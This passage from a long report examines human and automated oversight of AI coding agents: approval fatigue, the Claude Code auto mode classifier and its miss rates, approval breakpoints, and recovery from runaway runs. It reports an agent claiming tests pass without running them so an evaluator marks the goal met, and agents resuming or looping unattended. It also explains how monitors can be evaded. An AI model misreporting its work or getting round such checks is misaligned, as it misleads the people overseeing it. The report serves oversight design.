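The plan comes closest to meeting all four, although it can't show whether the repair will work. The finished change contains that evidence, so merging it unread is a particularly wasteful failure.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in its earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

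The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are checking commands, because it leaves out which ones they reject. If one prompted command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts, which is more than users do now. Someone who rejects 3% of prompts at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but misses nearly every dangerous command.

The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is probably right, but the two kinds of rejection don't mean quite the same thing. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, users who don't approve a plan keep planning and tell the agent what to change, so some of the 39% may be small revisions by people who liked most of the plan.

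Many users have also removed the permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without automated review, these users would often have no review at all.

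### Planting a dangerous command

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

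The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals also show how many commands both blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. These testers would have added almost nothing as a second check, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

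About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click through quickly may be the ones who reach 50 prompts.

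A more basic weakness of the study is that the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a test environment would protect them. A developer with a live customer database has more reason to read the prompt. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but probably not enough to offset this. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier, so the comparison covers only one of the two possible errors.

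Anthropic commissioned the study and has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the classifier as part of Claude Code and earns more when customers run agents for longer. The same announcement promotes long unattended runs and reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

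To supplement the experiment, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

The experiment could not measure real consequences like these. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto mode percentage falls without any reduction in harm.

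### How auto mode decides

Auto mode began as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it first for the Team plan and warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. After the August change to the Pro, Max and Team plans, Anthropic extended the default further. It states that, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting or an organisation's configuration overrides this.

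The harness first applies any rules the developer has written and lets some routine actions run. It then sends the rest to the classifier, except for a few that go straight to the user. In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, gave a yes-or-no answer. If it flagged the action, the model examined the same material again and reasoned step by step before deciding.

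| The classifier sees | The classifier does not see |
|---|---|
| The user's messages | The working agent's explanations |
| The agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups | The results of those tool calls |
| The project's standing instructions | The contents of files and web pages that the agent has read |

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also leaves out tool results so that hostile text in a file or web page doesn't reach the classifier. The /goal evaluator described earlier does receive the material withheld from the classifier, because it needs test output to judge whether the work is done.

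If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent names a particular job, this restriction prevents the classifier from distinguishing a job number the agent looked up from one it guessed. Of the four conditions, the classifier meets those for time and power to change the outcome, but Anthropic deliberately limits its evidence.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach. According to Anthropic, an interactive session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in question, so manual approval may last for a single click.

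In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic originally had the harness end such a run once refusals reached either threshold. Under the current rules, according to Anthropic, the harness refuses the action and the agent keeps working. A pipeline that relied on the run stopping after repeated refusals to bring in a person now needs its own rule for when to stop and do so.

OpenAI offers a similar choice in Codex. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of who holds authority in agent systems, identifies three configurations: a user approves actions, a separate reviewing model approves them, or the agent acts without approval from either.

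### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier can block a harmless action (a false alarm) or allow a dangerous one (a miss). Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents and found a rate of 0.4%. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier allowed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

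The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the slower second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented to it.

At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks prevented harm.

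An independent test produced a much higher miss rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services. They varied how precisely each request named its target, how many items it could cover and how much was at stake. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs that the request did not cover. A fixed policy determined which items the agent could touch.

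The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an isolated environment, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one item outside the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 actions that stayed within the request. The classifier reviewed only 160 of the 253 actions because the harness did not send it the rest. Among those 160, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the safe ones.

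| Dangerous actions tested | Who ran the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases from Anthropic's employees | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous planted commands | A vendor hired by Anthropic | 11% |
| Artificial attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 7% |
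| 142 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

The 81% is consistent with the 17%, as Ji and colleagues stress. Anthropic's 52 cases arose by accident in ordinary work, while the stress test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary hard to find. The stress test also counted an action as unsafe if it affected any item outside the request, however minor the damage, whereas Anthropic's cases were ones that a person had objected to. And the 81% includes actions that the classifier never saw, so it describes the whole permission system.

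Neither figure predicts a given firm's rate. A team whose developers write precise requests will probably be closer to Anthropic's figure, and one that tells agents to "clean up the old jobs" on a shared system may be closer to the stress test's. The stress-test figure also depends on the mix of tasks. One of the four kinds, deleting stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would have been 64%.

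The stress test has other limits. It used one agent model, simulated tools and the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. A language model judged the individual actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The permission system slightly raised the share of whole tasks that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% to 32.8%.

### "People approve almost everything, so automated review is safer"

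This argument for auto mode has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users approve almost every permission prompt.
2. They therefore miss most dangerous commands.
3. A classifier catches more of those commands.
4. So replacing the prompts with a classifier makes agent runs safer.

Good evidence shows that Claude Code users approve almost every prompt about a single action. This isn't true of plans, so the evidence doesn't show that people are poor reviewers of everything an agent presents to them.

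The premise that reviewers miss most dangerous commands depends on the experiment with planted commands. The approval rate can't establish it, because most commands are harmless. The testers in the experiment had nothing at stake, so they may be a poor stand-in for developers protecting their own systems. But developers would have to block dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier. Some careful reviewers may manage that, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every action carefully.

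There is strong evidence that a classifier catches more obviously dangerous commands than a human reviewer does. Nobody has compared the two on ambiguous requests, because Ji and colleagues tested no human reviewers. A person may do better on those, since whoever typed "my stale job" knows which job is theirs and the classifier has to infer it. That knowledge helps only if the person reads the prompt, so a fatigued reviewer could do just as badly as the classifier.

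A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because auto mode also lets agents do more. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the classifier let through more than the testers did. An increase that large seems unlikely for the same work, but a firm that moves from a few supervised sessions to hundreds of overnight runs could reach it.

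A firm could let the classifier handle routine actions and ask a person about a few consequential ones, but the conclusion also assumes that it must approve either everything by hand or nothing. When people review fewer actions, it matters more which ones they review. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

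With that qualification, this is a good argument for replacing routine prompts. It doesn't support dropping the review of plans or finished work, because the classifier checks only whether an action is permitted.

### More changes than reviewers can read

Reviewing finished work avoids the stream of prompts, but agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company as its volume of code changes grew. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before merging.

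The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the monthly number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The company closed the gap mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which human reviewers left at least one written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

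These percentages understate the change, because the total tripled. The table converts them into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| What a person did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | About 150 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | About 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they had not stopped reviewing. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number of silent approvals grew about threefold. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or it may be the unread merge from the earlier table, and the records don't show which.

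The decline in review looks like a result of volume rather than of reviewers neglecting AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to receive a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed AI-written changes less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for it. Reviewers' comments per 1,000 changed lines have also fallen by roughly half since early 2024, for both human-written and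 AI-written changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or automated tools may now catch the small faults people used to comment on.

Thinner review had no visible effect on quality at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending for AI tools.

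Automated review may not relieve the remaining human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a developer survey and interviews, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of code. The interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

A rule that requires human approval doesn't ensure a thorough review. Auto mode's classifier blocks an agent by default from merging a pull request that no person has approved, but a person can satisfy that rule by approving without comment. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how thoroughly people review as well as how often, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and track code that nobody has read.

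## Breakpoints: where a pipeline must wait for a person

Once a firm has decided which changes need a person's approval, it has to make the pipeline wait for that approval. It can do this with a breakpoint, at which the harness halts, saves its state and waits for a person's answer.

Suppose the online shop wants to let each customer store several addresses. An agent must copy the address columns from the customer table into a new table and later delete the old columns. Programmers call such a change to a database's structure a migration. A faulty migration could send orders to the wrong addresses, and restoring last night's backup would lose every order placed since.

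### What makes a pause a breakpoint

| Mechanism | What sets it off | What the run does |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | The harness records an event | Continues |
| Notification | The harness sends a message | Continues, unless something else has paused it |
| Wait timer | A rule in the pipeline | Pauses, then continues without an answer |
| Agent's question | The model chooses to ask | Pauses, if the harness supports questions |
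| Breakpoint | A rule in the harness | Pauses until a person answers or a stated default applies |

GitHub offers both a wait timer and required reviewers for deployment jobs. The timer can delay a job for up to 30 days, but the job then proceeds even if nobody has looked at it.

*SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, separates pauses that the harness imposes from questions the agent chooses to ask. Both halt the run at the same place, but the agent won't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. A breakpoint before a live migration stops the run no matter how confident the agent is.

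A feature called a checkpoint may not wait for a person. Microsoft's *Agent hooks in Azure SRE Agent* describes "custom checkpoints" for an agent that handles faults in cloud systems, but these are automated evaluators, like the Stop hooks in Claude Code, and a model or a script gives the answer. If the check itself fails, the default is to let the agent stop. A rejection without a reason counts as approval, and by default three rejections from a model-based check force the agent to stop.

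### The parts of a breakpoint

In the migration, a breakpoint works as follows:

1. The trigger fires because the next command would change the live database.
2. The harness saves the conversation, the files and its position in the program.
3. It shows a reviewer the proposed command and the evidence for it.
4. The reviewer gives one of the permitted answers, such as approve, reject or edit.
5. The harness loads the saved state and continues, without repeating actions it has already taken.

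The saved state matters because the reviewer may take days to answer, and the server may restart in the meantime. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) warns that a case paused without stored state can't be completed. It also suggests an ordinary ticket queue when the work doesn't continue inside the same program after approval. Caldeira's *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (2026) describes a July 2026 change to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The change lets an agent wait without holding a server connection open.

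Tools differ in what they show the reviewer. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* says the company's Agents SDK gives the developer's program the agent's name, the tool and the arguments. These details identify the action but not the reasons for it. Babysitter, which takes agents through a defined sequence of steps, lets the developer attach files such as a plan or a test report. a5c-ai's guide to the feature, *Breakpoints* (2026), warns that an attachment may appear empty if the agent hasn't written the file before the pause.

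Babysitter can direct a question to named reviewers and require one answer, all answers or a majority. In a Claude Code session, however, the model presents the question and passes on the reply, so an accurate record of the decision depends on the model relaying both correctly.

Pipeline designers also have to decide which answers a reviewer can give. a5c-ai recommends that a rejection never end the process, and its sample code revises a plan until somebody approves it, with no cap on the number of rounds. With this design, a reviewer who thinks the shop should abandon the migration needs a separate "stop" answer.

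### Resuming without repeating work

In LangGraph, the developer divides the work into steps called nodes and calls the "interrupt" function where the run should pause. According to LangChain, the company that develops the framework, LangGraph restarts the whole node from its first line when a person's answer arrives. This time, interrupt returns the answer and the node continues.

Any code before the interrupt therefore runs twice. If the node emails customers about tonight's maintenance and then asks a developer to approve the migration, customers receive two emails. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect.

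Asking two questions in one node is also risky because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. If the code skips the first question when the node restarts, LangGraph could apply the approval of the rehearsal to the live migration.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a different method for agent-written code. After approval, the harness reruns the code from the start but takes the results of completed calls from a log, so only the approved call and the code after it have new effects.

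In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that no two handled pauses and crashes the same way. CrewAI repeated completed steps that had outside effects, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph preserved recorded work across an interrupt but repeated some of it after a crash.

Duplicate answers caused a more serious failure. When several processes answered the same pause at once, the approved action ran once for each process in 36 of 40 test settings, and almost that many times in the other four. Two separate machines duplicated the action in all ten repetitions. This could happen if two colleagues click "approve" at the same moment or a server resends a request, and the shop could then copy every address twice.

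Khan's repair makes the first process claim the approval in shared storage before any step runs, and refuses the others. The tests show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does in deployed pipelines.

### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed step, such as the end of planning | A wrong approach, before work begins | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
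| An irreversible action | A harmful command, before it runs | Harmful actions that the rule doesn't recognise as irreversible |
| A score below a threshold | Work that the check recognises as poor | Poor work with a high score |
| Spending above a threshold | Expensive runs that make no progress | Cheap mistakes, such as deleting a table |
| Repeated failure | Over-persistence at one obstacle | Work that is wrong but produces no error |
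| Declared completion | False completion, if the evidence reveals it | Harm done during the run, and runs that never declare completion |

A fixed step is the easiest trigger to program because it requires no judgment. A trigger for irreversible actions needs a rule to identify them, and simple rules miss some of them. In one of OpenAI's examples, the harness requests approval if an email's subject line contains the word "refund". An email with the subject line "Your order" that promises a refund in the body would go out without review.

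An approval step can also leave out some kinds of action. Microsoft says that in Review mode, Azure SRE Agent asks an administrator before it changes Azure infrastructure, but can send emails and post to Teams without showing an approval button. A firm that wants to control those actions has to add its own hooks or access policies.

A breakpoint triggered by a quality score can miss work that needs review. In one a5c-ai example, the run pauses after a round of work if the score is below the target and at least one round remains. The run doesn't pause if the score is wrongly at or above the target. It also doesn't pause after a low score in the last permitted round, because no rounds remain, so it can finish below its target without reaching a person at that breakpoint. Another a5c-ai example closes both gaps by requiring approval before a merge, regardless of the score.

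For the migration, one trigger at the live change and another when the work is declared complete cover the two most damaging errors. A trigger based on spending or repeated failures mainly saves money and time.

### When nobody answers

A breakpoint needs a default for silence. The harness can keep waiting, refuse the action, end the run or proceed.

| System | If nobody answers | If the run is non-interactive |
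|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Waits indefinitely | Waits, provided the program has stored its state |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Leaves the tool call pending until the developer's program supplies a decision | The same, though for some tools code can approve immediately |
| Claude Code, deferred call | Keeps the session for 30 days by default, then deletes it | Deferral works only in this mode |
| Claude Code, permission prompt | Leaves the action waiting for the user | Refuses the action if it can't show a prompt and no hook decides |
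| Babysitter | Waits, and can resume after the session times out | The job hangs, unless the developer skips or automatically approves the breakpoint |
| Cloudflare Workflows | Waits up to a limit that the developer sets, seven days in the main example, then raises an error | The same |
| GitHub required reviewers | Fails the job after 30 days | The same |
| Azure SRE Agent | Doesn't make the proposed change in Review mode | Proceeds by default in scheduled tasks and incident plans |

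Claude Code's deferral lets a hook pause an unattended run at a tool call, so that another program can collect a person's answer and resume the session. Anthropic states that deferral works only when the model makes a single tool call in the turn. If the model makes several, Claude Code issues a warning, ignores the deferral and applies the normal permission rules, which may allow the action. A developer who relies on deferral during a migration should therefore make sure that those rules block changes to the live database.

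For automated jobs that hang at a breakpoint, a5c-ai suggests either skipping the breakpoint or approving automatically when the quality score reaches its target. Skipping would remove the breakpoint from the job that deploys to customers while keeping it for a developer who is experimenting. Automatic approval relies on the score instead of a person, but the score may be what the person was supposed to check.

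If no one answers an approval request, proceeding makes sense only if the firm can easily undo the action. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling and recording agents' actions, treats a timeout as a rejection, which is safer for a live database. Waiting indefinitely also does no immediate harm, but if approval arrives three weeks later, the database may have changed since the request.

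### Why an approval should cover one action and one version

*Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when someone checks it from whether the approval is still valid when the system acts. A pipeline can act on an approval that is no longer valid even if the reviewer did everything right.

The research paper *Loop Engineering: Version-Bound, Evidence-Gated Coordination for Production Coding Agents* (2026) treats an approval as a receipt that the harness can use once. The receipt is valid only if all six of these conditions hold:

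| Condition | Error it prevents in the migration |
|---|---|
| An authorised person gave the approval | The agent approves its own script |
| The task and environment match | The harness uses approval for a test copy on the live database |
| The version matches | The agent edits the script after the reviewer reads it |
| The action is within the approved scope | Approval to copy addresses also allows the agent to delete the old columns |
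| Nobody has used the receipt | A retry runs the migration again |
| The approval is still fresh | The harness uses last month's approval |

The harness can compare versions by calculating a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever a file's contents change. If the script's hash differs from the one on the receipt, the reviewer has to approve the new script.

A script can become wrong after approval even if nobody changes it. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves an invoice payment, and the company then blocks the vendor. The payment request is the same, but the approval no longer authorises it. Likewise, if a colleague adds a "country" column to the customer table after the approval, the script may copy incomplete addresses. The receipt should therefore include the version of the table as well as the script.

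Even a check immediately before the action can be too early, because another program may change the table between the check and the write. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) requires the system to check and write in one indivisible step.

A breakpoint doesn't help if the agent can bypass it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that gives the credentials for the final action to a separate program, which compares the stored approval with the reviewed material, the policy version and the path the run took. The paper tests this design on artificial workflow plans and by replaying 271,035 recorded traces. These tests support using the design for audits, but they don't show that it prevents harm in a live pipeline.

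Widely used tools often allow broader approvals. In OpenAI's SDK, an ordinary approval covers one tool call, but the "always approve" option covers every later call to the same tool in that run, even after the program saves and reloads the run. If the tool can run any database command, a reviewer who chooses this option for a harmless row count also approves a later deletion. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, even a single ordinary approval can cover a series of mouse and keyboard actions.

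Editing a request during review raises a similar problem. When another system controls approvals, LangChain advises developers to submit the changed request as a new job instead of using the reviewer's answer to rewrite the old one.

### A migration with four breakpoints

The following design assumes that the agent writes and tests the migration script on a copy of the database and has no password for the live one. A separate program holds that password and runs the script only with a valid approval.

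| Breakpoint | Trigger | Evidence shown | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent finishes its plan | The new table, every program that reads the old columns, and how to go back | End the run after seven days, with nothing changed |
| Rehearsal | Three rehearsals fail, or spending reaches $50 | The errors, the remedies tried and the cost so far | End the run and keep the copy and the records |
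| Live change | The script is ready for the live database | The exact script and its hash, row counts and test results from the rehearsal, and proof that the backup can be restored | Refuse, and require a new approval for the next maintenance period |
| Deletion | The agent declares the migration complete after a week of live use | Differences between the old and new addresses, and any program that still reads the old columns | Keep the old columns |

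The live change only copies addresses, so the shop can return to the old columns if something goes wrong. Deleting those columns removes that option, so the deletion has its own breakpoint, and the columns stay in place if nobody answers. The pipeline stops at the rehearsal breakpoint only if there is trouble, so a smooth run needs three answers.

Someone other than the person who started the run should decide whether the live change goes ahead. GitHub has an optional setting that prevents people from approving deployments they started. Without it, a developer on the list of reviewers can approve their own job, which needs only one approval to proceed.

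Suppose the agent runs 200 commands during this work. One reviewer approves each command, while another responds only at the breakpoints. The times are assumed for illustration.

| | 200 command prompts | Three or four breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time for each | 20 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Total reading time | 67 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes |
| Average wait for an answer | 1 minute | 4 hours |
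| Total waiting time | 3 hours 20 minutes | 12 to 16 hours |
| What the reviewer sees | One command at a time, before its result | The plan, the rehearsal results and the final comparison |

Breakpoints save a careful reviewer little reading time and can make the migration take longer. But with breakpoints, the reviewer reads the material that shows whether the migration works, such as the row counts. Someone who approves 200 commands instead may never see those counts, and the approval fatigue described earlier makes them likely to spend three seconds on each prompt and finish in ten minutes.

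No person reviews the other commands. This is acceptable here because a mistake would damage only the copy, but it wouldn't be if the agent held the live password throughout.

### Delay and the settings that remove the wait

A firm can shorten the wait by making someone responsible for answering. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. Developers may change the agent's instructions or tools while a run waits, so OpenAI advises storing a version marker with the saved state and resuming with the matching code. It also warns that the saved state can include the application's own data, so developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

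Some products make it very easy to avoid delay by turning the breakpoint off. Babysitter offers the reviewer an "Always Approve" option by default. The developer can also set it to approve a breakpoint automatically after a chosen number of consecutive approvals, although this setting is off by default.

Consecutive approvals are weak evidence that a breakpoint is unnecessary. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, if each answer is independent, a reviewer's first three answers will all be approvals 91% of the time. At the 61% approval rate for plans, this happens 23% of the time. A rule that removes a breakpoint after three consecutive approvals would therefore remove it soonest for reviewers who approve almost everything, including those who don't read the requests.

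Microsoft similarly suggests that firms start Azure SRE Agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then let it act alone in situations where they consistently approve its proposals. This is reasonable for restarting a test server, and Microsoft still recommends Review mode for production incidents. But the agent-wide setting defaults to Review, while each new incident plan or scheduled task defaults to acting alone. A team that checks only the agent-wide setting could wrongly believe that a person approves every infrastructure change.

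In Babysitter, a "never auto-approve" rule overrides every setting that would skip the question, and a5c-ai's example applies one to production deployments. The shop could use the same rule for the live change and the deletion. The rule doesn't help if the developer's code skips the breakpoint in automated jobs. The shop should therefore also rehearse the whole pipeline with nobody answering and confirm that the database stays unchanged.

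## What users can do about an unreviewed run: stop it, undo it, document it, complain

If a pipeline has no breakpoint, or somebody has turned it off, the user may first learn of a bad run from a broken program or a bill. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. He had asked Codex to revive a project, and it had reviewed the same data over and over on a computer he accessed remotely. A poor connection had kept him from checking it. The loop cost him just under $500.

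A user should stop the run, revoke its credentials, restore what it changed, and then list any effects that can't be reversed. The order matters because a process still running can undo the repair.

### Stopping the run and everything it started

Walking away from an agent doesn't reliably stop it. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In *AI agent triggered itself when I was at lunch*, a thread on its forum, a user describes leaving the agent's questions unanswered until an architect could help. The user last worked with the agent at 10:55 on 1 July 2026. At 12:28, the usage log recorded a run of 24.1 million tokens, which used 40% of the user's premium allowance on the first day of the billing month.

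Cursor's forum team said that an agent left in the middle of a turn can resume when the computer wakes from sleep or reconnects to the network. They agreed that resuming while a question is still unanswered is a bug. Until Cursor fixes it, they advised users to press Stop before the computer goes to sleep.

A job on a provider's servers can also continue after it has reported an error. In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* (2026), a user describes giving a long document to one of Google's research agents. The agent reported a failure and showed no token use, but according to the user it kept running for 92 hours and read more than 26 million tokens. Another user in the thread found a series of requests that stayed "in progress". Users therefore have reason to check the provider's own records for unfinished jobs, even after an error message.

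Sometimes the agent has stopped, but the program it wrote is causing damage. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio* (2026), a user describes running an app that Google's app-building agent had written. The app called a Gemini model in a loop whose exit condition never became true, and each call cost money. The user had to stop the app itself, because stopping the agent would have made no difference.

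Stopping a run completely means stopping the agent, any agents it started, background commands, scheduled jobs, programs that restart the agent, and anything the agent has deployed. The user should also turn off automatic credit purchases. According to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, a task can push the credit balance below zero, and later purchases may go towards that debt first.

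Next, the user should revoke every key, token and password that the run could use. This blocks new requests from processes the user has overlooked. For the online shop, these are the database password, the email service key and the deployment token. Other programs that share a key will also stop working, which is a good reason to give each agent its own.

Revoking a key may not cancel a job that the provider has already accepted. The Deep Research user turned off the key, and Google's notice of the overspending arrived four days later. The account doesn't show how much of the job ran after the key was off.

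### Restoring files and listing what can't be restored

Before restoring anything, the user should copy the changed files and the logs, because a restore can overwrite the evidence. If the project uses version control, which keeps earlier versions, the user can save the agent's changes on a separate branch and return the main branch to the last good version.

Databases need their own snapshots. If the agent reset the shop's table of customer accounts, restoring last night's copy of the whole database would also erase today's orders. The developer should load the copy into a separate database and restore only the damaged records from it.

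Effects outside the shop's own systems need a list, with an action for each one.

| Outside effect | What the shop can still do |
|---|---|
| Emails sent to customers | Send a correction to the same addresses |
| Payments or refunds made | Ask the payment company at once whether it can cancel or reverse them |
| Data deleted from another company's system | Ask whether that company has a backup and how long it keeps it |
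| Passwords or customer records exposed | Replace the passwords, check who opened the records and tell the customers |
| Model calls charged to the account | Save the usage records and dispute the charge |

The list also identifies the affected persons whom the shop has to contact, such as a customer who received the wrong refund.

### Records that explain why a run continued or stopped

Suppose the shop's developer sets the goal "all tests in test/auth pass" and goes home. In the morning, Claude Code shows the goal as achieved, but customers can't reset their passwords. The developer might find the following in the records.

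| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The last test output comes before the last edit. After the edit, the agent wrote only that the tests should now pass |
| Evaluator's verdicts and reasons | "Not yet met" after the first stretch. "Met" after the second, because the agent had reported a repair |
| Rule configuration | The condition did not require a test run after the last edit, and no Stop hook was active |
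| Tool version | Which edition of the vendor's documentation applies |
| Timestamps | The edit came at 02:14 and the verdict at 02:15, but the tests take six minutes |
| Usage records | No charges after 02:15, so no further model calls took place |

Together, these records show that the run stopped because the evaluator accepted a claim as evidence. The shop can prevent a repeat with a script that runs the tests. If the records showed that a Stop hook had exited with code 2 and the run had ended anyway, before reaching the cap on consecutive blocks, the fault would probably lie in the harness, and the developer would have a bug to report to Anthropic. For a Codex goal, the developer should keep the working model's audit and the tool call that marked the goal complete, because there is no separate verdict.

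Incomplete records make a complaint harder. Cursor's agent chat had no timestamps, so the user who went to lunch could tell when the run happened only from the usage log. The user then sent Cursor the ID of a different, much smaller request, and the forum team had to find the right one. Checking the ID against the run's time and token count avoids this mistake. Usage logs can also show how many model calls followed one prompt. In *Pro Plan Burned in 10 Minutes by Background Agent Calls*, a Cursor user reports finding nearly 50 in under ten minutes after a single prompt.

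Users can't count on the provider to keep these records available. Albergotti says a software fault had erased all his Codex chats before the loop began. *Codex/ChatGPT Credits Disappeared, Usage History Missing* (2026) reports that paid credits and their usage history vanished from the same dashboard. By default, Claude Code deletes a session with a deferred call after 30 days. Records can also arrive late. The delay can be up to 30 minutes at Replit, a service for building apps with an agent, and was apparently four days in the Deep Research case. A user should therefore export everything immediately and check the usage page again a few days later.

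### What happened when users asked for their money back

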